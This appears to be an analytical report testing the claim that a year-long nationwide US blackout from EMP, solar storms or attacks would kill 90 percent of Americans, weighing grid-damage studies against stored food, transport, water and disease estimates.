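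The Task Force also questioned EPRI's funding. Some Task Force members said that EPRI had a history of giving plausible scientific reasons for policies the utilities already preferred. Horton's slides show that 63 utilities joined the EMP project at its launch in 2016, and the Task Force confirmed that the Energy Department had not paid for it. Utilities could more easily pass on to customers the cost of protecting transmission lines than the cost of protecting power stations, and the Task Force suspected that this had influenced what EPRI studied first.

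The other side was not independent either. Oak Ridge National Laboratory paid Metatech for its 2010 reports, including Kappenman's study and *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010). According to the National Academies, which held a workshop on space weather in 2008, Metatech had also studied solar storms for the EMP Commission and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Commission's 2017 report relies on Metatech for much of its physics, so the two are better counted as one source. Some campaigners also promote particular products. In a letter warning the government that an extreme solar storm could result in millions of deaths, the Secure the Grid Coalition (2025) recommended spending about $4 billion on one named device.

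The evidence now favours the view that E3 from a single weapon would ruin a small number of transformers. Weiss and Weiss concluded in 2019 that the studies of E3 were incompatible and that readers would mostly have to decide which institution to trust. That is no longer quite right, because EPRI has published its assumptions, temperature limits and results for each target, and critics can test how changing an assumption or limit affects the results.

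### E1 is harder to rule out

The evidence on E1 is worse, and laboratory tests have given conflicting results. The EMP Commission exposed control equipment to a simulated pulse, and every system it tested failed. Its protective relays malfunctioned or broke at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, according to the Task Force. The relays EPRI tested failed at between 15,000 and 80,000 volts. EPRI did not name the makes and models, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested tougher relays or tested them differently.

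EPRI estimated from its own tests that a moderately powerful E1 would disrupt or damage about 5 percent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in an interconnection, and a severe one about 15 percent, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. An interconnection is one of the three large, mostly separate grids that serve the eastern states, the western states and Texas, and all three would have to fail to cause a nationwide blackout.

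EPRI concluded that E1 and E3 together could cause a blackout across several states but not the whole country. According to the Task Force, EPRI's estimate of the load lost on the eastern grid was about 40 percent of the load lost in the August 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people. If the number of people affected scales with the load lost, that is about 20 million. The Task Force thought EPRI's estimate was far too optimistic, because the 2003 blackout started with overgrown trees touching a few lines, and E1 would cause faults at thousands of points at once.

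EPRI did not regard its finding on E1 as conclusive, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, because nobody knew how damaged relays would behave in a real event or how damage to generator controls would affect the grid later. EPRI also expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities had installed protection against E1. At the time, it was starting to test such protection at a little over a dozen of the country's tens of thousands of substations.

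So EPRI's forecast of a normal recovery applies to a better-protected grid than the one that existed when it published. With unprotected controls, operators would have to find broken relays, replace them and run substations by hand, which could take weeks but probably not a year. Utilities can store spare relays much more easily than spare transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tons.

### Geomagnetic storms

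Kappenman's study is the main source for the claim that a solar storm could leave much of the country without power for a long time. He simulated a storm in which the magnetic field at ground level changed by 4,800 nanotesla per minute, ten times the rate that brought down Quebec's grid. In his worst case, the country would instantly lose more than 70 percent of its electrical service. Weiss and Weiss cite the version he presented to the National Academies workshop, in which more than 300 transformers are damaged or destroyed and 130 million people lose power.

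Kappenman got the figure of 130 million people from the regions where the grid would collapse, and the figure of 300 transformers by counting those that would carry more than 90 amps in each phase. People often combine the two numbers as if all 130 million would have to wait for new transformers, but many of them would live in areas where operators could restart the grid without new equipment. Kappenman wrote that recovery could plausibly take months in many parts of the affected regions. Participants at the workshop also heard that full recovery might take four to ten years, but that is the time needed to rebuild the system, and power would return well before the last transformer arrived.

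The count of 300 transformers at risk depends heavily on the threshold. Kappenman chose 90 amps to be cautious, and found that a threshold of 30 would roughly double the count. Thirty amps is about what one transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey could tolerate, and the 1989 storm destroyed it. He also pointed to the South African utility Eskom, which lost 14 or 15 large transformers (he gives both numbers) in the storms of late 2003, at a rate of change below 100 nanotesla per minute. These losses are the best evidence that storms can ruin transformers far from the poles. But he acknowledged that other units had carried more than 30 amps without any sign of permanent damage.

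A threshold in amps also ignores how long the current lasts, a flaw EPRI criticized in the EMP studies. In its 2022 work, EPRI simulated 5,000 amps, more than fifty times Kappenman's threshold, in its 89 models for the few seconds that the opening part of E3 lasts. None of the models exceeded its temperature limit, which shows that peak current alone can't predict damage. The result does not show that Kappenman's transformers would survive a storm, which can drive current in bursts of several minutes over a day or more.

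GiveWell and Kappenman measure the severity of such a storm differently. GiveWell describes the 1859 storm as about twice as powerful as the 1989 storm. Kappenman's factor of ten is for the rate of change at the worst places on the ground, and he expected a once-in-a-century storm to be about three times as strong overall as the 1989 storm. He called his evidence for a local rate near 5,000 "anecdotal." *In the Dark* (Cogan, 2011) records an Army War College workshop where he gave the range as four to ten times the 1989 storm. The workshop's stated aim was to gain momentum for preparedness, so its claim that restoration would take "months or years" on a national scale is closer to a campaign message than to a finding.

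Past storms also partly test his model. He estimated that a storm of a strength seen about once in 30 years would expose some 216 American transformers to harsher conditions than the Salem unit experienced. He listed three storms, in 1972, 1982 and 1989, in which the magnetic field changed by more than 2,000 nanotesla per minute at latitudes relevant to the American grid. None of them destroyed hundreds of transformers anywhere. This is a weak test, because the worst of each storm may have hit areas with few power lines.

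The industry replied in 2012 through NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces standards for the grid. NERC concluded that geomagnetic storms would make the grid temporarily unstable but would not destroy transformers on a wide scale. It also complained that nobody could check Metatech's results because the company kept its computer code private. The objection is fair, but NERC's own report was no easier to trust. According to Weiss and Weiss, NERC had not validated its model against past storms, and outside experts had not reviewed it. Pry said that a small group of employees and utility insiders had written the final draft in secret.

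NERC's standard requires utilities to prepare for a storm with an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre, which NERC regards as the upper limit for a once-in-a-century storm. It based this limit on the previous 30 years of storms, the largest of which was the Quebec storm. Los Alamos researchers estimated a median of 13.6 volts per kilometre for a storm like that of 1859, and another analysis suggests that a once-in-a-century storm could exceed 21. NERC therefore seems to underestimate how strong a storm could be, even if Kappenman was too gloomy about the effects.

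Later estimates of the number of people affected are lower, starting with 20 to 40 million from Lloyd's (2013). Lloyd's put the greatest risk between Washington and New York and estimated that outages would last from 16 days to one or two years, depending largely on whether utilities had spare transformers.

More recently, *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton et al., 2024) estimated that overheated transformers in a once-in-250-years storm would cut off about 5.7 million people. A summary in Eos, a magazine about Earth and space science, gives up to 5 million for such a storm and 3.5 million for a once-in-a-century one. According to Eos, the researchers also compared the model's output with measurements from Tennessee substations during the May 2024 storm, which is more checking against the real grid than NERC did. But they left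 the spread of failures from one part of the grid to the next for future research. Kappenman's 130 million came from that kind of collapse, so the newer figure does not refute it. A reasonable reading is that a few million people might wait for new transformers while many more lose power for hours or days.

### Physical attack

The most quoted claim about the grid is that a physical attack on nine substations could black out the country from coast to coast. It comes from an analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the analysis in March 2014. FERC's staff identified about 30 critical substations and modelled how power would flow if several of them failed together on a day of heavy demand. Weiss and Weiss repeat the finding as if it were about nine transformers, but one substation can house several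 transformers.

A power-flow model shows whether the remaining lines could carry the load. It does not show how likely an attacker would be to succeed at nine well-separated sites on the same day, how much of the grid its operators could restart around the damage, or how long that would take. The newspaper also quoted an internal memo that put the outage at 18 months or more. The power-flow model could not have produced that figure, which rests on a judgement about replacing equipment.

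Real attacks have been much smaller. Gunfire at the Metcalf substation in 2013 damaged 17 transformers, and repairs took 27 days, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers, and crews restored the last of them within about four days. These cases are good evidence of how damage to one or two sites affects the grid, but they provide almost no evidence of what would happen if nine were damaged.

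### Cyberattack

The attack on three Ukrainian distribution companies in December 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In both cases the equipment that carries the power was mostly intact, and staff could switch it back on by hand. After the 2015 attack the companies' control centres took months to return to normal, but their customers had power throughout.

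Two attacks are a small sample, and both hit a grid whose staff were used to running it manually. An American utility with more automation and fewer people at its substations might take longer to restore power. Attackers have also had ten years to improve. Still, an analyst who predicts a year-long outage from a cyberattack has to assume that the attacker could destroy hundreds of transformers or generators, or keep knocking the grid down, and none of the outcomes so far supports that assumption. Anyone estimating the uplift from an AI system should give that assumption its own probability.

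### Replacing what breaks

How long a blackout lasts after real damage depends on how many transformers fail. Weiss and Weiss put the world's output of high-voltage units at fewer than 100 a year, a figure that is old and probably too low now, but it is enough for a rough comparison. At 100 a year, and with every factory working on American orders:

8 transformers (EPRI's worst case at 50 V/km) ≈ 1 month of world output

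49 transformers (EPRI's worst case with the Los Alamos field) ≈ 6 months

300 transformers (Kappenman's storm) ≈ 3 years

A government could move emergency orders to the front of today's queue of two to four years, but it could do little to speed up transport. Kappenman noted that the largest units are too heavy to fly in, that shipping takes weeks, and that moving a mid-sized one a short distance through a big city can take a week.

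Utilities could instead replace failed transformers with spares. American utilities have pooled some spares since 2006 through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, whose members commit to sell units to one another after a terrorist attack. Kappenman doubted that sharing could work on a large scale, because transformers in the north-eastern states came in so many voltages and designs that one utility's spare often would not fit another's substation. Pooled spares would probably cover most of the losses in EPRI's estimates, but only a small part of those in Kappenman's.

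Even his worst case leaves a lot of the system standing. In the north-eastern quarter of the country, which he expected to suffer most, he estimated total generating capacity at about 430,000 megawatts. With the 90-amp threshold, power stations with about 64,000 megawatts of that would lose the transformers that connect them to the grid:

64,000 ÷ 430,000 ≈ 15 percent

With the 30-amp threshold, about 30 percent of the region's generating capacity would lose its transformers. Kappenman stressed that the lost stations would include most of the region's nuclear capacity, and that many of the smaller surviving stations might lack fuel or staff. The transmission network would also be in poor shape. But 70 to 85 percent of the region's generating capacity would still have working transformers, and a government could ration what those stations produced.

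That year would be very different from the one described in the testimony. Most people might have a few hours of power a day, while some districts stayed dark for many months, as parts of Puerto Rico did after Hurricane Maria. None of the calculations above yields a complete national blackout that lasts a year. People get that result by combining the area affected in a study of collapse with the duration in a study of damage. The closest case, an attack with several nuclear weapons on a grid with unprotected controls, also has the least published analysis.

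| Cause | Area | Duration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMP, one weapon | Several states; perhaps 20 million people on EPRI's estimate, more if E1 does worse than it expects | Days to weeks for most; months where transformers fail | Fair for E3, weak for E1 |
| EMP, several weapons | Possibly most of the country | Unknown; months are plausible | Very weak; EPRI modelled only one weapon |
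| Extreme geomagnetic storm | 5 million people (Oughton and colleagues) to 130 million (Kappenman) | Hours or days for most; 16 days to 2 years where transformers fail (Lloyd's) | Fair for collapse, weak for the number of ruined transformers |
| Physical attack | Tens of thousands of customers so far; the whole country in FERC's model | About four days so far; FERC's model gives no duration | Good for one or two sites, weak for nine |
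| Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers at most in the two Ukrainian cases | One to six hours | Good for past attacks, very weak for a long blackout |

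## Testing the argument that most people would starve

The engineering studies give little support to a year-long blackout of the whole country, but suppose it happened anyway. The death fraction would then depend mostly on food and water. Members of the EMP Commission got to 90 percent with the carrying-capacity argument. They never set it out in steps, but it needs five premises:

1. Without electricity, a country can produce and deliver only as much food as it did before it had electricity.
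2. Before it had electricity, the United States had a population of N.
3. N was about as many people as the country could then feed.
4. Nothing fills the gap. There is no fuel, partial power, stored food, imports or rationing, and people do not move to where the food is.
5. The population falls to N within about a year.

If all five premises are true, the share of people who die is 1 − (N ÷ today's population). The arithmetic is correct, but the premises are much weaker, starting with the choice of N.

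### The base year decides the answer

The Commission and its chairman gave three different values for N. The table applies each to a country of 300 million people, the round number that the Commission used in 2008, and adds a fourth value for comparison.

| Base | N | Share who die |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's "basically rural economy" (2008 testimony) | 30 million | 90 percent |
| The 1800s (Commission's 2017 report) | under 60 million | over 80 percent |
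| 1900 (Commission's 2008 report) | 76 million | 75 percent |
| 1930, when most farms still had no electricity | 123 million | 59 percent |

Nothing in the argument justifies choosing one row over another. Cities had electricity in 1930 and some farmers had tractors, so 1930 is a generous choice. But 1900 is an imperfect comparison too, because the country then had a dense network of steam railways and coal-fired mills that no longer exists.

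The second row comes from the EMP Commission's July 2017 report, which the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water* quotes at length. The Commission wrote that an extended blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people". This is stronger than "many people", the wording in its 2008 report, but it is still not a percentage.

Graham's 30 million may come from the number of people who lived on farms in 1900. The EMP Commission's food chapter, which he presented to Congress on the day he gave his number, puts that farm population at about 30 million. Farm residents were 39 percent of the population, and they fed the other 46 million people as well as themselves. The match could easily be chance, since the country's total population in 1860 was also about 30 million. If Graham did have the farm population in mind, he left out everyone else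 the farmers were feeding.

### A past population is not a ceiling

The third premise, that the country could not have fed many more people than it had, is wrong for 1900. The United States had 76 million people because of its birth rate and immigration, and it had food to spare. It exported wheat and fed most of its corn to animals, which provide as food only a fraction of the calories they eat.

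A rough calculation shows how much slack there was. In the decades around 1900, American corn yields averaged roughly 25 bushels an acre. A bushel of corn weighs 25 kilograms and contains about 90,000 kilocalories. Farmers now harvest corn for grain from 88.5 million acres, according to USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026). (USDA is the US Department of Agriculture.) Suppose yields on that land fell all the way back to 25 bushels and people ate the corn themselves, at an emergency ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day:

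88.5 million acres × 25 bushels × 90,000 kcal ≈ 199 trillion kcal a year

340 million people × 2,100 kcal × 365 days ≈ 261 trillion kcal a year

The corn land alone would supply about three-quarters of the ration for the country's current population. Wheat, soybeans, potatoes and grazing animals would add to that. With the same year's yields, the carrying-capacity argument implies that three-quarters of the population would die.

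Modern America would do worse than the America of 1900 in other ways, and the Commission was right to stress them. Only about 4.5 million people lived on farms when it reported. To match the share in 1900, a country of 340 million would need about 130 million people living on farms. Farm families in 1900 had horses, hand tools, wells and a winter's food in the cellar. Today's farmers depend on factory-made fertiliser and buy seed each year, mostly hybrid corn that does not breed true. Their chickens live in sealed barns and depend on electric fans and feeders. Food processing is just as automated, and the Commission doubted that the industry's workers were numerous or skilled enough to do the job by hand.

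A country that lost all its modern farm inputs and used up its food stocks could be in serious trouble, but that would take time, and the claim is about deaths within a year. Carrying capacity is the number of people a country can feed indefinitely from what it grows. In the first year, people can also eat food already in storage.

### A calorie budget for the United States

USDA surveys those bins four times a year. The March issue of USDA's *Grain Stocks* (2026) counted 9.02 billion bushels of corn and reported that 4.28 billion had gone since December, so the December stock was 13.3 billion. The June count from USDA was 5.29 billion. By 1 September, just before the new harvest, it was 2.10 billion, according to The Sentinel's *U.S. corn ending stocks up 35% from last year* (2026), which carried the USDA release. Dividing each stock by the daily ration for 340 million people gives:

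| Date | Corn in store (billion bushels) | How long it would feed everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | 13.30 | 55 months |
| 1 March 2026 | 9.02 | 37 months |
| 1 June 2026 | 5.29 | 22 months |
| 1 September 2026 | 2.10 | 9 months |

September is the worst month for a blackout to start, but it is a good month for wheat, which farmers harvest earlier. The country had 1.85 billion bushels of wheat on 1 September. A bushel of wheat has about as many calories as a bushel of corn, so this adds nearly eight months:

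(2.10 + 1.85) billion bushels × 90,000 kcal ÷ 714 billion kcal a day ≈ 498 days

The corn and wheat would last 14 months even if people wasted 13 percent. This estimate assumes that farmers lose the entire crop standing in the fields, and it leaves out soybeans, rice, sugar, cooking oil, meat and everything in shops and kitchens.

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, made a fuller version of this calculation, estimating how long the United States could last if every crop died at once. He assumed the same 2,100 kilocalories and 13 percent waste. His estimate was 21 to 22 months if the crops died in September and almost 70 months if they died in December. Stored crops accounted for about 20 months of the September estimate. Richards used older data and also counted soybeans, so his total for crops differs from the 14 months above, but both are longer than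 the blackout.

The country's 1.5 billion chickens, 74 million pigs and 92 million cattle could in principle provide more than five months of food, but Richards counted only about six weeks' worth in his estimate because he expected the rest to spoil. He assumed that slaughterhouses and freezers would still work. In a blackout people would save less, though they could keep cattle alive on grass.

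The surplus is this large because Americans eat little of their corn directly. USDA expects total use of 16.3 billion bushels in the current marketing year, including 3.3 billion for export. The remaining 13 billion bushels, most of which will go to livestock and ethanol plants, contain about 9,400 kilocalories per person per day, or four and a half rations. Stopping corn exports for a year would free more than a year's food for everyone.

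The Commission had most of the figures it needed for this calculation. In its recommendations, it put private grain stocks at more than 255 million tonnes. At about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, that would have given 300 million people their ration for nearly four years. The government's reserve was 1.7 million tonnes, about nine days' supply, and nearly all of it was set aside for emergencies overseas. The Commission recommended that the government plan how to process and deliver the private grain, but its members did not account for that grain when they testified about a missed harvest. On today's figures, missing a harvest would not exhaust the country's calories within the year, even if the blackout began in September.

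A day's ration is about 590 grams of dry corn. People who live on little else for months develop pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that killed thousands in the American South in the early twentieth century. Treating the corn with lime, as Mexican cooks traditionally do, prevents pellagra, and soybeans would supply the missing protein. Babies, the very old and people with certain illnesses could not live on this diet. The budget covers only what would keep most adults alive for a year, since their survival is the point in dispute.

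### Getting the grain to people

Getting food to people would be harder than having enough of it in the country. The corn is mostly in the Midwest, and most people live elsewhere. Shops hold one to three days of food, and regional warehouses hold a month's supply. Many households have several days to a few weeks of food at home. The Commission estimated that a person without any food becomes almost helpless after two weeks and usually dies within one or two months. So grain would have to start reaching people within weeks, and reach nearly everyone by about the second or third month.

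The tonnage is manageable:

340 million people × 0.59 kg ≈ 200,000 tonnes a day

A large grain train carries about 10,000 tonnes, so twenty such trains a day could carry the whole country's ration. The rail industry says a gallon of diesel moves a ton of freight nearly 500 miles. If the average haul were 1,000 miles, the trains would burn around half a million gallons a day, well under 1 percent of the diesel the country normally uses. Moving the grain on from the trains would take about 10,000 truckloads a day. The Commission describes a New York warehouse that sends out more than 480,000 pounds of food daily. The same weight of dry corn each day would feed about 370,000 people.

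About two-thirds of the September stock is already off the farm, in places such as elevators, mills and terminals. The Sentinel's figures for corn and wheat there add up to 2.61 billion bushels, or about eleven months of rations. A government could reach this grain first because many elevators stand beside a railway line. Emptying them takes a modest amount of electricity, which a diesel generator at each site could supply.

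The trains might still not run. Dispatchers need communications, signals need power, and crews would have to be willing to leave their families. According to the Commission, railways had enough backup power and supplies for days or weeks of reduced service. In 2008 it also called for tests of whether an EMP would disable modern locomotives, so it evidently did not know. If a pulse did disable most locomotives and trucks, the transport calculation above would be useless. The calculation is much more relevant to a cyberattack or a solar storm, which would not damage the vehicles.

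Fuel is probably the tightest constraint. Petrol stations and pipelines would stop working, but fuel would remain in storage tanks. Port terminals, for example, keep 10 to 20 days' supply. They usually pump it out with electric pumps, but the Commission expected them to improvise another way if the power stayed off. A government would have to seize diesel early and keep it for trains, farms and water pumps. If it let people burn the stock in generators and traffic jams for the first month, it might not have enough for the remaining eleven months.

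CNA, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, reached a similar view of ordinary disasters in 2017. It examined whether the government should pay grocers to hold extra food for emergencies and found that they already had enough. In one metropolitan area, the shelf-stable goods on hand far exceeded what officials thought they would need to feed 300,000 displaced people a day. The difficulty in the first two to four weeks would be getting the trucks, drivers, fuel and access needed to deliver the food, which could end up trapped in distribution centres.

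CNA's finding supports the claim that delivery matters more than supply, but it also weakens the case for optimism. CNA studied disasters that hit one region while the rest of the country kept working. Even in those disasters, it judged that outsiders could not replace a dense city's broken supply chain and could only help it recover. In a national blackout, every city would need that help at once.

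Planning was also thin when the Commission looked. The federal plan for a food shortage assumed that a disaster would affect about 10,000 people and that nearby schools and small institutions could feed them for three days. The law requires the president to make sure that food stocks are ready for mass feeding, but officials had used it to buy food and hand out supermarket coupons. Hoarding would start on the first day, before any rationing scheme existed. Almost no one running the scheme would have rationed food on this scale before, and some farmers might not want to give up their grain for a promise of payment.

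People could also move to where the food is. The carrying-capacity argument doesn't account for city dwellers leaving, although the Commission noted that the loss of food and water after Hurricane Katrina was a major reason people evacuated New Orleans. Moving tens of millions of people with little fuel would be dangerous, and crowds on the road spread disease and could strip farms of seed and breeding animals. But a family that reaches a grain town in Iowa has a much better chance of surviving than one that stays in a high-rise.

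A better estimate of deaths from hunger would therefore start with delivery:

share who starve ≈ share whom no food reaches before their own reserves run out

For 90 percent of people to starve, food deliveries would have to miss them for months, even though the country had more than a year's grain, and they would have to stay where they were. That could happen if the state and the railways both collapsed in the first weeks and never recovered. Whether they would is a question about government and transport, which evidence about nineteenth-century farming can't settle.

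### Farming without industry

A one-year blackout contains one harvest, so the next question is how much farmers could bring in. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how yields of corn, wheat, rice and soybeans would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. The paper fits a regression to yields from around 2010 for small squares of farmland across the world, predicting yield from nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery use, climate and soil. It then reduces the farming inputs and calculates the new yields.

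They modelled two phases. In the first year farmers still have diesel, because the fuel already in tanks worldwide is more than a year's supply for agriculture. They have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, no irrigation from electric pumps, and little manure, since people have eaten most of the livestock. After that there is no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide at all, and cattle pull the ploughs. The losses were:

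| Crop or region | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |
| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |
| North America, all four crops | about 30 percent | almost 48 percent |

Some heavily industrialised areas lost 75 percent or more.

The true losses would probably be larger, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. They had no usable data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' skills, and they expected most of the factors they left out to increase the losses. A deeper weakness is that the method compares farms that use tractors with farms that do not. Farmers who work without tractors today have animals, tools and a lifetime of practice that an Iowa farmer whose tractor has run out of fuel would lack. The model also fits the data only moderately well. It predicted that rice yields would rise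 by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which the researchers thought might reflect poor data.

Even so, the corn crop could fall by four-fifths and still supply enough calories for 340 million people. Their ration, if it came from corn alone, would require about 33 bushels an acre on today's corn land. USDA's latest forecast for the 2026 crop is 179.6 bushels an acre, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). A 30 percent cut would leave about 126 bushels, and a 48 percent cut would leave about 93. Earlier research estimated that yields would fall 60 percent, to pre-industrial levels, which would leave about 72.

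Survival would also depend on how many acres people could plant and pick without machines. At 93 bushels per acre, they would need about 31 million acres, roughly a third of the present corn area. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that one animal could work 5 hectares, fewer than is typical, because modern cattle are not bred for draft work. At that rate, the work would take about 2.5 million of the country's 92 million cattle. But the country has hardly any yokes, animal-drawn ploughs or people who know how to train an ox. If farmers went into the second spring with no fuel and no preparation, they could lose most of the crop for lack of harness.

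In a blackout of a year or less, farmers would mostly face the conditions of the first phase. If the government reserved diesel for them, the autumn harvest would be smaller than usual but still enormous. Farmers usually dry corn with gas and electric fans before storing it, but they could leave it standing in the field for longer and accept some loss. The serious danger to farming comes with longer blackouts, so an estimate of the fraction of people who would die within one year should not include deaths from a famine in the third.

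Richards considered what a country could eat if it had no farms. He favoured bacteria that live on natural gas. Companies already sell these bacteria as animal feed. Feeding the whole United States this way would take about 16 percent of its gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. He assumed that only the crops had died and industry was intact. A country without a grid could not build or power those factories, so this remedy would not work in a grid collapse, although his figures for stored food still apply.

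### Imports and the rest of the world

A country that stopped exporting corn and wheat would not need to import calories, but it would badly need diesel, medicines, water-treatment chemicals and generators. Other countries could ship these supplies if they still had power. Most dockside cranes at the ports the Commission visited ran on grid power with no backup, but ten at a terminal in Baltimore ran on diesel. Some cargo ships carry their own cranes, and vehicles can drive off others, so ports would still operate, but slowly.

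If the whole world lost power, trade would shrink. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) took the later-year yields of Moersdorf and colleagues and cut each country's exports by the same proportion as its yields. Most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their food imports. The usual loss for wheat was 20 to 30 percent, but some African and European countries lost 40 to 60 percent. Existing groups of trading partners mostly stayed together.

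This is a minimum estimate of the disruption, because a country in the model that loses 30 percent of its crop exports only 30 percent less, whereas a frightened government would probably export nothing. The model also leaves out prices, export bans and broken ports, and it cannot create new trade routes, so it can't show the United States changing from the world's leading food exporter into a country that needs help. It is still useful evidence against the fourth premise, because even a worldwide loss of industry need not end trade.

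Jehn and colleagues also point to deaths abroad that the American debate leaves out. The United States is so central to the food trade that a large fall in its harvest, or its complete withdrawal from the trade, would disrupt supplies across the network. If the American government kept the country's corn at home to feed its own people, the world market would lose exports equal to about a fifth of normal American corn use. Some of the people who died because of an American blackout would live in countries that import American grain, and the "90 percent of Americans" estimate does not include them.

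### Water and disease

People would die of thirst long before they starved, and the Commission expected shops to run out of drinks in one to three days or sooner. It cites Montreal in the ice storm of January 1998 as an example of how quickly a city can get into trouble. The two treatment plants that served 1.5 million people lost power, leaving the region with enough water for four to eight hours. Officials considered evacuating the city, but then the utility restored power to the plants.

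Water is also much harder to move than grain. At 3 litres each per day, 340 million people would need about a million tonnes daily, five times the weight of their corn. Moving it would take some 50,000 truckloads a day. Tankers could supply a town but not the whole country, so people would have to get water where they are.

People must have 3 litres of water a day, less than 1 percent of the roughly 100 gallons (380 litres) per person that households use. A utility that could run one pump for an hour a day, or open a tap at a reservoir, could keep people alive without restoring normal service. In some systems, gravity provides some of the pressure. About 15 percent of utilities, mostly in cities, serve more than three-quarters of the population, so officials would know fairly well where to send generators and fuel. But the largest plants draw about 100 megawatts, which the Commission considered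 impractical to back up, and supplying them would probably require restarting a power station. If even that were impossible for a year, people in dry cities such as Phoenix would have to leave within days or die.

Most Americans live within reach of a river, lake or stream, so in most places the main danger would be contaminated water. When Hurricane Floyd knocked out the pumps at one Baltimore sewage plant in 1999, the plant spilled 24 million gallons of waste. Boiling water to make it safe would be harder, because many modern gas stoves will not light without electricity. Iodine tablets or a few drops of household bleach also disinfect water, but most people do not keep much bleach.

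The Commission compared the situation to that of poorer countries, noting that about 1.3 billion people in the developing world had no safe drinking water and that disease took a devastating toll on them. Yet their populations did not fall by anything close to 90 percent. Americans would have less experience of living with bad water and less immunity to some of the diseases, but they would have more education and would start with a large stock of soap, bleach and medicines.

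How many would die of disease depends heavily on simple treatment. Without it, severe cholera can kill about half of the people who get it, and with prompt rehydration it kills fewer than one in a hundred. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one American in ten caught something as dangerous during the year:

no treatment: 10 percent × 50 percent = 5 percent of the population, or 17 million people

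prompt rehydration: 10 percent × 1 percent = 0.1 percent, or 340,000 people

Rehydration mixture is clean water with salt and sugar, so the fifty-fold difference depends mostly on whether people know the recipe and have fuel to boil the water.

An estimate can't simply add deaths from lack of water to deaths from hunger, because a water failure would also disrupt the food supply. As the Commission pointed out, people who spend the day looking for water do not go to work, and they would include train crews, diesel drivers and grain elevator staff. Food would have to start moving within weeks, but thirst and stomach illness would arrive within days. If water failed everywhere in the first week and nobody restored even a trickle, the workers might be gone before the first grain train left, leaving a year's supply of corn in the bins. This is the most plausible way for a long blackout to kill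 a very large share of the population, and it depends little on the size of the harvest or the population in 1900.

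## Comparing other estimates of deaths in a long blackout

Other bodies have estimated the effects of a long blackout without starting from the population of the nineteenth century. The US National Research Council estimated that a regional blackout lasting weeks or months would kill hundreds or thousands of people. Lloyd's and the British government have described very large blackouts in words and scores. A team of heat researchers modelled how residents of three American cities would fare in blackouts of the same length, and estimated 6 deaths in one city and more than 13,000 in another. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the area and duration covered, the causes of death counted, and the methods used.

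### A region without power for weeks or months

A committee wrote the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* in 2007 for the Department of Homeland Security, but security concerns delayed its publication until 2012, according to the National Academies' *The Resilience of the Electric Power Delivery System*, which summarises a follow-up workshop. The committee considered an attack in which a few well-informed people destroy substations and transformers, leaving large regions without grid power for weeks or even months. In extreme weather, this could cause "hundreds or even thousands of deaths" from heat stress or long exposure to cold. The committee gave no estimate of deaths in mild weather, and it expected that an attack on the grid would not immediately kill many people.

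The committee showed no calculation for this range. The sentence comes at the end of a passage about money, where the committee scaled up from the past: the largest disruptions so far had cost nearly $10 billion, so a much bigger one might cost hundreds of billions. The death toll may come from similar reasoning. The same chapter cites the ice storm of January 1998, which cut off 1.67 million customers. There were 28 deaths in Canada and 17 in the United States, a significant fraction of them from the lack of power. With about 2.5 people per customer, this gives:

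45 deaths ÷ 4.2 million people ≈ 1 per 100,000

1 per 100,000 × 50 million people ≈ 500 deaths

The figure of 50 million matches the number of people who lost power in the August 2003 blackout. A longer outage or a larger region would raise the death toll into the thousands, so the committee's range is roughly what you would get by simply scaling up the deaths from a bad storm.

That approach is weak because it assumes the conditions of the 1998 storm, when the rest of the continent had power and could send help. The committee also counted only deaths from heat and cold. It recommended backup generation for water pumps and warned that repair crews might run short of food, water and fuel, but it left deaths from those failures out of its range. Hundreds or thousands of deaths is a reasonable estimate for a regional blackout of a week or two in bad weather, but it is closer to a minimum for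 one that lasts several months.

The committee also described a milder blackout than Pry did, in which a regional power system would be "at least partially disabled". Many people would presumably have some electricity some of the time.

### Scenarios without a death toll

*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a scenario published by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a cyberattack that cuts power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. According to SecurityWeek, the hackers damage 50 generators, and the economic damage comes to between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Lloyd's said that water supplies would suffer as electric pumps stopped and that mortality rates would rise as health and safety systems failed, but it did not say by how much. The report was about the insurance implications of a cyberattack, for which a range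 of financial losses was more useful than a range of deaths.

Readers can still use Lloyd's cyberattack scenario for a figure on the number of people affected, as long as they don't confuse it with the 2013 Lloyd's study of solar storms. The scenario's severe outcome depends on the assumption that hackers could break the generators. The National Research Council, by contrast, thought that cyberattacks alone were unlikely to cause long outages and would mainly make a physical attack worse.

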